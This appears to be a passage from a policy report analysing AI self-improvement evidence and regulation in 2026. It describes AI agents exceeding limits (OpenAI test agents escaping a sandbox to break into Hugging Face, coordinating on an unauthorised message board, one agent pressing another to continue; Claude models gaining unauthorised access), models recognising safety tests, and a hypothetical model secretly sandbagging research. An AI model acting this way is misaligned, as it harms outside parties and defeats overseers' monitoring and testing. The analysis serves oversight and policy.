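Bostrom's equation does not specify how fast AI would improve itself. A model with one parameter, $r$, makes it easier to see what that speed depends on. Software efficiency here means how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If $r = 2$, researchers who do as much work as all their predecessors combined make software four times as efficient.

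Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the efficiency of its software. Each doubling of efficiency then makes research twice as fast. But the easy ideas run out, so each doubling also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

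| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 27 years |

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if below, but acceleration alone is not enough for a fast takeoff. With $r = 2$, the first five doublings take 17 months and the next five take only three months, which might be too fast for any parliament to respond. With $r = 1.2$, the second five doublings still take more than a year.

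### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that both triple every year, which gives $r = 1$, the line between speeding up and slowing down.

Both growth rates are uncertain. The collected estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from 1.5 times, for small models, to ten times, and those of growth in research staff run from two to three times a year. Different pairs of these numbers give very different values of $r$.

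| Yearly gain in efficiency | $r$ if research effort triples each year | $r$ if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (the largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The bottom row is probably too high, because the estimate of a tenfold gain dates from 2026, and research effort may have grown much faster than usual by then. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, the published figures are compatible with either a feedback loop that dies out or one that keeps accelerating.

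The main objection to the model is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products. If half of research progress depends on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the speed of AI researchers multiplies output by only $\sqrt{2}$. In the $r = 2$ case this cancels the acceleration, so every doubling takes six months. If researchers can do nothing without more experiments, faster AI would only spend more time waiting for results. An attempt to measure how well extra research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

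Some new algorithms also work well only in large training runs. If companies stopped adding chips, these algorithms would eventually stop helping. Supporters of a pause could welcome this bottleneck, because it makes a fast takeoff less likely and limits on computing power more effective.

### What Anthropic and METR measured

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported that the amount of code each engineer added to the company's systems per day had grown about eightfold since 2024. It also compared Claude's research decisions with people's. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

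If code and everything else that goes into research matter equally, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by only $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. The increase is smaller if the extra code is longer or worse than the code people used to write.

In a company survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but people are bad at estimating this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the fourfold figure very unlikely and tentatively estimates about 1.55 instead. It also estimates that if everyone did work four times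 as fast, AI progress would speed up only about 1.75 times, because they would not have more chips.

METR then studied Anthropic much more closely, with the equivalent of about two and a half staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

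Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI.

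METR's figure fits Anthropic's survey better than Redwood's guess. If AI alone raised the pace from 1.2 to 1.9, AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. By Redwood's conversion, that speedup would require a workforce a little over three times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved since the spring, so both estimates could have been right at the time.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate of 1.9. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation METR gives for the difference is that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

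*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, shows that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the published scores well. The jump may have come partly from the model being larger, which would be a one-off gain. METR had already ruled out a jump alone, and growth at 1.63 times the old rate is still a large acceleration.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence might help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions don't hide a simple proof in either direction.

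The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can quickly check. METR reports that AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that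 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything, and the public version would have misled readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

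Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the observed acceleration was already enough to meet the threshold.

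Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate its progress, because it was about to sell shares, and reasons to play it down, because it faced regulation. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down.

### A different picture at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains.

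Both statements could be true. AI may have kept DeepMind on its old trend when progress would otherwise have slowed, or AI's help may have become important only after the October report. DeepMind may also have started later than Anthropic. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), an employee who had worked on model training said that Google hadn't prioritised AI agents for coding while it was busy defending its search engine from ChatGPT.

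AI has therefore very probably sped up research on well-specified tasks at one leading developer, perhaps by a lot. The evidence for the whole industry is weaker. METR's assessment is evidence against the view that AI can't make AI research go much faster, but it is consistent with doubting a fast takeoff.

### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

If AI progress has doubled in pace, the time left until superintelligence depends on whether the pace keeps rising. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old rate. It will take five years if the pace stays at double, a little over two if the pace keeps doubling every year, and about 18 months if it doubles every six months. One year of benchmark scores, with the error bars METR reports, can't distinguish these cases.

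The shortest of these timelines resembles the one that worried many readers of METR's report. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI self-improvement without people might be less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for compounding, although researchers often discover a bottleneck only when they reach it.

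Acceleration in calendar time doesn't show that improvements are getting easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. In each generation, the system has to help build a successor that can make a similar gain with less work, or a bigger gain with the same resources. A company could fail this test and still speed up by putting more AI workers onto problems that keep getting harder.

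Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself without more people or chips. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. If $r = 1$, research effort has to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by about 15% per point, to keep the pace of progress from falling.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI had made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain per point would be

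$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

At 9%, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last, nearly the same as in the $r = 0.7$ row of the first table. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but appears to be getting stronger. An average since early 2025 also doesn't show the most recent changes separately.

Their conclusion depends heavily on $r$. If $r$ is 2.1, as the estimate of a tenfold yearly gain suggests, the loop needs a gain of only about 7% per point, so the 9% based on the survey's figure of four would be enough. If Redwood's figure of 1.55 is closer to the truth, the gain per point was under 3%, which would be too little even with $r$ at 2.1. Both $r$ and the gain per point are disputed, so the calculation makes a runaway loop look unlikely for the period it covers but can't exclude one in 2027.

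### TasteVal

Better judgment could ease the bottleneck in computing power, because a researcher who chooses good experiments needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill in *TasteVal* by giving AI models eight research problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

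Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

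This sounds like the start of a runaway loop, and Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what it would imply in two forecasting models. In one, the chance that better research judgment alone would set off an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the other, by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop became self-sustaining for most plausible values, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers and more than about 30% went to experiments, the loop would not sustain itself at all. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations.

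Three of their other results point the other way. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much computing power they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth didn't accelerate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as it usually is in real research, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 submissions they sorted by originality had a genuinely new component, because the models only tuned, combined or modified known methods.

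The lack of inventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human experts' submissions contained none either. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to invent something. But tuning won't produce an advance like the Transformer, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains need new ideas.

Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose a company uses half its computing power on a task that AI can make more efficient and half on one that it can't. Even if AI improved the first task so much that it needed no computing power, the company's overall efficiency would only double. During the doubling, its progress would look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the tasks that METR's benchmarks and TasteVal cover.

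### AI systems that hold back

Salib argues that an AI which can't solve alignment should fear its own successor, which would stop the loop for a different reason. So far the models seem willing to help build their successors, since Anthropic's researchers use them for this every day. A defender of Salib could reply that today's models don't understand their situation well enough to be afraid, or don't have lasting goals for a successor to threaten.

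A model may also never face the choice Salib describes, because thousands of copies each write a piece of code or run an experiment and none of them decides whether the successor should exist. A model trying to prevent its successor could secretly do slightly worse research. Its developers would see slower progress and might blame diminishing returns. That might delay a takeoff, but nobody could plan on it, so Salib's advice that regulators should work harder on other dangers is sounder than the hope that AI will restrain itself.

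### Fast research in a slow world

A self-sustaining loop in AI research might not transform the rest of the world quickly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

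Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model. AI's narrow skill at improving algorithms could accelerate while the broader abilities that most jobs need grew at their usual speed. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in three years. Local opposition had also led American developers to cancel data-centre projects worth $85 billion.

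Slow adoption is a good reason to expect unemployment and economic upheaval to arrive gradually. It is less reassuring about an AI takeover, because an AI company can use its own models the day it finishes training them, and hackers can use AI without waiting for their victims to reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is therefore most reassuring where AI can have an effect only if people cooperate.

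### The gap between developers

A decisive strategic advantage also requires the leader to be far ahead, and nobody is far ahead on public tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models, which anyone can download, as more competitive than ever. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of its index. The best open-weight models were some months behind. Jaffe and Sherburn excluded three Chinese models (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5) from their trend because none was among the leading models when it came out.

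A gap of a few months could still grow. Suppose two developers start level, and one gains 29 points a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace on its own index, while the other gains 20. After a year the leader is nine points ahead, which is equivalent to about four times as much computing power by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. The rival would need another five to six months to reach the leader's level at the end of that year. That lead would be commercially valuable, but it's hard to see how it would let anyone defeat the rest of the world. If the difference in pace kept widening, the lead after three years would be much larger and more worrying.

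Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and more revenue pays for more chips. Todd also shows that such figures can easily mislead. The industry's total revenue growth seems to be speeding up partly because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total each year, which could happen even if no company's growth rate changed.

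A more serious weakness of public tests is that they mostly compare models that companies have chosen to release, although METR also looked at the scores of unreleased Anthropic models. A company that uses its best model only for its own research could be well ahead without anyone outside knowing. The more useful a model is for research, the more reason the company has to keep it from competitors. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it believes it knows things that would help its rivals catch up. Such a lead could be fragile if a few leaked pages would be enough to shorten it.

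Published scores are decent evidence that no company had a decisive advantage from the products it sold in 2026. They provide little evidence about the models used inside the laboratories, and no evidence about whether a company that pulled ahead could overpower governments, armies and other companies' AI. METR had inside access to only one developer for its assessment, so it couldn't measure how far Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of or behind other companies'.

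## Evidence of other AI harms and the rules it would support

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's computers although nobody had told them to. They didn't have to improve themselves first, and they didn't come close to taking over the world. Harms like this give governments a reason to act even if both premises are false. But a harm supports a demand only if the demand would have prevented or reduced it, and several of the campaigns' demands would have done neither in this case.

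### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system.

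METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently. METR counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they set up without permission.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked on a task. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part.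 The attack didn't raise the agents' scores, because most of them already had the answer that OpenAI's grader required and wrongly believed that it would require more.

OpenAI and other testers have reported similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another unreleased OpenAI model, which the company paused after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of AISI's 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI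 cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents.

### Whether poor security explains the attack

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) blames OpenAI more than its models, arguing that the company turned off its own safeguards, built a faulty test environment and exposed another business to harm with no outside oversight. Klonick also thinks that tales of unstoppable models serve as advertising for the companies that make them and push lawmakers towards the wrong rules. The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees that OpenAI was sloppy. He points out that the test was meant to make AI systems break into computers, so it was no surprise that they did.

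OpenAI's findings support much of this. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but they were not running on these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how serious it was.

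Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them attacked a company without permission. Klonick and Newport both wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published the details. AISI's test better separates poor security from the model's own behavior, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The model had no barrier to break, but it still exceeded its task in about one run in five. Anthropic's four incidents are more ambiguous. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the instructions, it could have mistaken a real company for part of the simulation.

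Developers may be able to reduce this behaviour. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its newer model showed a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run AI agents. That result comes from controlled tests, and even a low rate matters when a company runs many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had, say, a 3% chance of behaving this way, about 36 would do so. In July, agents also passed on what they had discovered to others.

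### A ban, a reporting duty or a halt

Taken literally, ControlAI's ban on any AI able to break out would cover the leading models of at least two companies, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach a similar level soon. The incidents support requiring whoever runs such a model to confine and monitor it. They don't justify a ban that broad, since the same model was far less dangerous with ordinary product safeguards.

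The case for compulsory reporting is stronger. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, told the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its model on 20 July. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, points out that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden internet access within two weeks of its occurrence in late May, a regulator would have known about it by mid-June, about a month before the attack.

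METR wants AI companies to log all incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. A regulator that collects reports of these incidents should ask for confirmed cases, because automatic flags can vastly outnumber real incidents. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those, and the search found only the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is one for every 2.3 million flags.

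The incidents also led to some voluntary pauses. OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the models it was preparing for release. At the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold while the company tried smaller ones. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. It resumed most of its work about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Both organisations paused because of a particular failure and planned to resume once they had dealt with it.

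PauseAI could reply that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the fault may lie in how the whole industry trains its models. OpenAI's pause also delayed its research while competitors were free to continue, and PauseAI wants a treaty to end that race. This is a good argument for making such halts compulsory, but a weaker one for stopping every large training run, including those of a company that has found and fixed the cause of its incidents.

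A rule triggered by incidents also depends on more small ones happening before a disaster. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That could be true if later models misbehave only when nobody is watching.

### Tests that models can recognise

PauseAI wants independent testers to approve every model before deployment. Their approval is worth much less if the model behaves differently during a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has noticed that its newer models can also recognize tests.

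Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of those runs and would have behaved well in them whatever its real tendencies. Only 40 runs are then informative, and the upper limit rises to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7\%.$$

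To get back to 0.3%, the tester would need about 25,000 runs.

This is close to the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it always does. It may also be just as suspicious when it works for real customers, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. But a model could also suspect a test without writing that down, so even the 40 runs may include some where it did. A regulator therefore needs to know how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and real use, which no test can establish by itself.

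A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more reckless, because it has less reason to be careful if it thinks nothing around it is real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and spent a lot of effort working out how its grader would score them. The same suspicion could make a model look safer than it is in an alignment test and make a hacking test more dangerous.

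Approval could instead depend on several kinds of evidence. A developer could submit records from training and from monitored use inside the company, then release the model to more customers in stages, and the regulator could withdraw approval at any point. Monitoring has limits too, since AISI reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. ControlAI's safety cases have the same problem because they depend on the quality of the tests and records behind them.

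Even perfect tests before deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was one that OpenAI used for internal research and didn't intend to release. To prevent a similar attack, PauseAI's demand for approval would have to cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

### Biological weapons and restricted models

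The best experimental evidence on whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous biology is fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial of this size can miss a real effect. Suppose half the novices had no AI and about four of them, or 5%, completed the tasks. If eight in the other half succeeded, the difference could easily be due to chance. The models were also from mid-2025. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. That is a company's judgement about its own model, whereas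 Hong and colleagues measured what people could do in the lab. Regulators will have to act on evidence of this quality, because nobody would want to wait for a larger trial to settle the matter.

Anthropic has responded by restricting who can use its models. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before others learned to attack it. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with extra safeguards. It now sells each model of this kind in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic,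 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Access rules like these work only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. If that takes seven months, software companies can fix many flaws in the meantime, but nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

Access rules can also shut out defenders. Bailey reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because analysing an attack looks much like launching one. The company had to use GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. Access rules therefore need a fast way to admit defenders.

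The biological risk supports ControlAI's proposal to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. But the rule should apply to models that have shown a dangerous ability. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would restrict many models that wouldn't help a terrorist and miss a small model trained on the right data.

### Jobs, power and gradual disempowerment

A cap on training would do little to protect jobs that existing models can replace. Suppose these models could do a quarter of an office's work but the office has so far given them only a twentieth. Even if all training stopped tomorrow, their share could still grow fivefold. In the earlier survey, nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment, which suggests that much of the adjustment may be still to come. A cap would still help office workers by protecting some of the other three quarters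 of the work. Unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes on the profits from automation would help with job losses from both existing and future models. ControlAI's plan would do even less than a cap here, since Miotti expects permitted AI to automate most labour.

Governments and companies already decide who may use the strongest AI. Klonick reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and Anthropic chooses which organisations get Mythos. A cap on training could strengthen companies that had already trained powerful models, because new competitors could not catch up. A single world project like ControlAI's GUARD could be worse, because the laboratory with the best AI would also decide who may use it. PauseAI's demand for democratic control addresses the problem more directly. It could mean published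 rules on access, a right of appeal to a court, and a ban on any one government or company controlling the body that decides.

Gradual disempowerment can begin with a sensible decision, such as Anthropic's use of Claude to review 9.2 million records of Claude's own behaviour because no staff could have read them all. OpenAI wants monitoring that works as fast as its agents and can eventually shut them down without waiting for a person when a problem is severe. A training cap would leave these arrangements in place, though it might stop the systems from becoming even harder to check. A rule could instead require people to check a random sample of the AI reviewers' decisions. For Anthropic's review, a sample of one in a thousand would be 9,200 records, which two people reading 20 a day each could finish in about a year. That would catch common errors, but probably not one that affects only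 a handful of records.

### What should trigger a rule

PauseAI and ControlAI both rely on a training compute threshold, which ignores the computation a model does after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, add that it will be increasingly hard to say what counts as training. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data, to restart failed runs, and to continue training a model after its release. If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, the regulator must also decide whether the rules cover the second model. These questions can be answered, but different states could answer them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just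 below the threshold.

A rule could instead apply to models with dangerous capabilities. This would target the danger directly, but such capabilities may appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to measure. Companies would also have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the model under the rule. This second problem is smaller if the regulator runs the tests.

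Another option is to regulate how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this can burden far more people than rules for developers do. Under a proposed Texas bill, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the website's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also work badly against a model that deceives its users, because users are unlikely to notice the deception.

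Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the developer as a whole. In their example, the rules would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI. They compare such a company to a bank rather than a drug maker, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, while a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. The rules could cover everything the developer does, including internal tests, computer security and the protection of secret algorithms. Courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, which they could do if a company split itself up to avoid the rules.

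The four approaches would catch different harms:

| Trigger | OpenAI's internal model of July 2026 | A small model that helps make a biological weapon | An employer's biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably covered | Missed | Usually missed |
| Tested capability | Covered if someone had tested it early enough | Covered once someone tests it | Missed |
| Use | Missed, because customers weren't using it | Covered only after someone misuses it | Covered |
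| Developer's spending | Covered | Missed if the developer is small | Missed |

Rules triggered by a developer's spending would best address what went wrong in July, but like compute thresholds, they would become less effective as training needs less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread to many developers. They warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would then threaten personal liberty and might not work, and they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A government could base most duties on spending and use tested capability as a second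 trigger for small developers. It would still want to track large data centres to find out who is training what.

### Two demands rewritten

A version of PauseAI's 10^25 FLOP limit that doesn't rely on the two premises could read:

> A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI needs the agency's approval before it trains a model substantially more capable than any it has already run under supervision. It must submit test results, training records and evidence from monitored use. The same rule applies to a smaller developer if one of its models has shown a dangerous capability in the agency's tests. The agency may refuse approval or withdraw it during training.

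Suppose the agency defines "substantially" as five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and takes four months to review each step. A company could then gain at most 15 points a year, about half of Anthropic's recent pace on Anthropic's own version of the index. It could train a cheaper model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP without asking the agency, as long as the model was no stronger than its existing ones. If a review found something nobody could explain, the agency would refuse the next step.

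The demand would become a limit on how fast AI can advance, with a power to halt development in an emergency. PauseAI's members might object that such a limit still lets companies reach superintelligence, and they would be right unless the agency was willing to refuse the final step to it. Companies would also want their models to score low on the index, so the agency would need its own secret tests and a way to detect models that underperform on purpose.

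ControlAI's ban on breakout needs a different change, from what a system is able to do to what its operator must do:

> Anyone who runs an AI system capable of breaking into outside computers must confine and monitor it, including during internal tests. If the system gains unauthorised access, the operator must stop the work involved and report the access to the regulator within three days of confirming it. The work may restart once an independent investigator has confirmed the cause and the repair. The operator must pay for any damage to outsiders.

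According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first accessed the internet without permission on 26 May, and agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. If the staff who noticed the problem in late May had confirmed and reported it at once, the regulator would have had about six weeks to act. OpenAI would also have had to stop the training involved, which might have mattered more than the warning, because the company found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the model's training runs.

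The rule works only if people who see signs of a problem recognise it and report it, which didn't happen at OpenAI. Staff would need the right to report directly to the regulator, and inspectors would have to read the logs from time to time without waiting for a report. The rule also depends on the operator having three days available. There was enough time in the intrusion at Hugging Face, but there would not be with a system that could seize control in an afternoon, so someone who expects such a system would still want ControlAI's original ban.

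## Treaty drafts, bills and opinion polls since the 2024 plan

Since ControlAI published its plan, researchers have drafted treaties to slow or stop AI, and US and UK legislators have proposed bans on superintelligence. Unions and faith groups have signed a declaration alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. Many of these people don't expect a sudden takeover, or don't mention one, and the rules they want differ accordingly.

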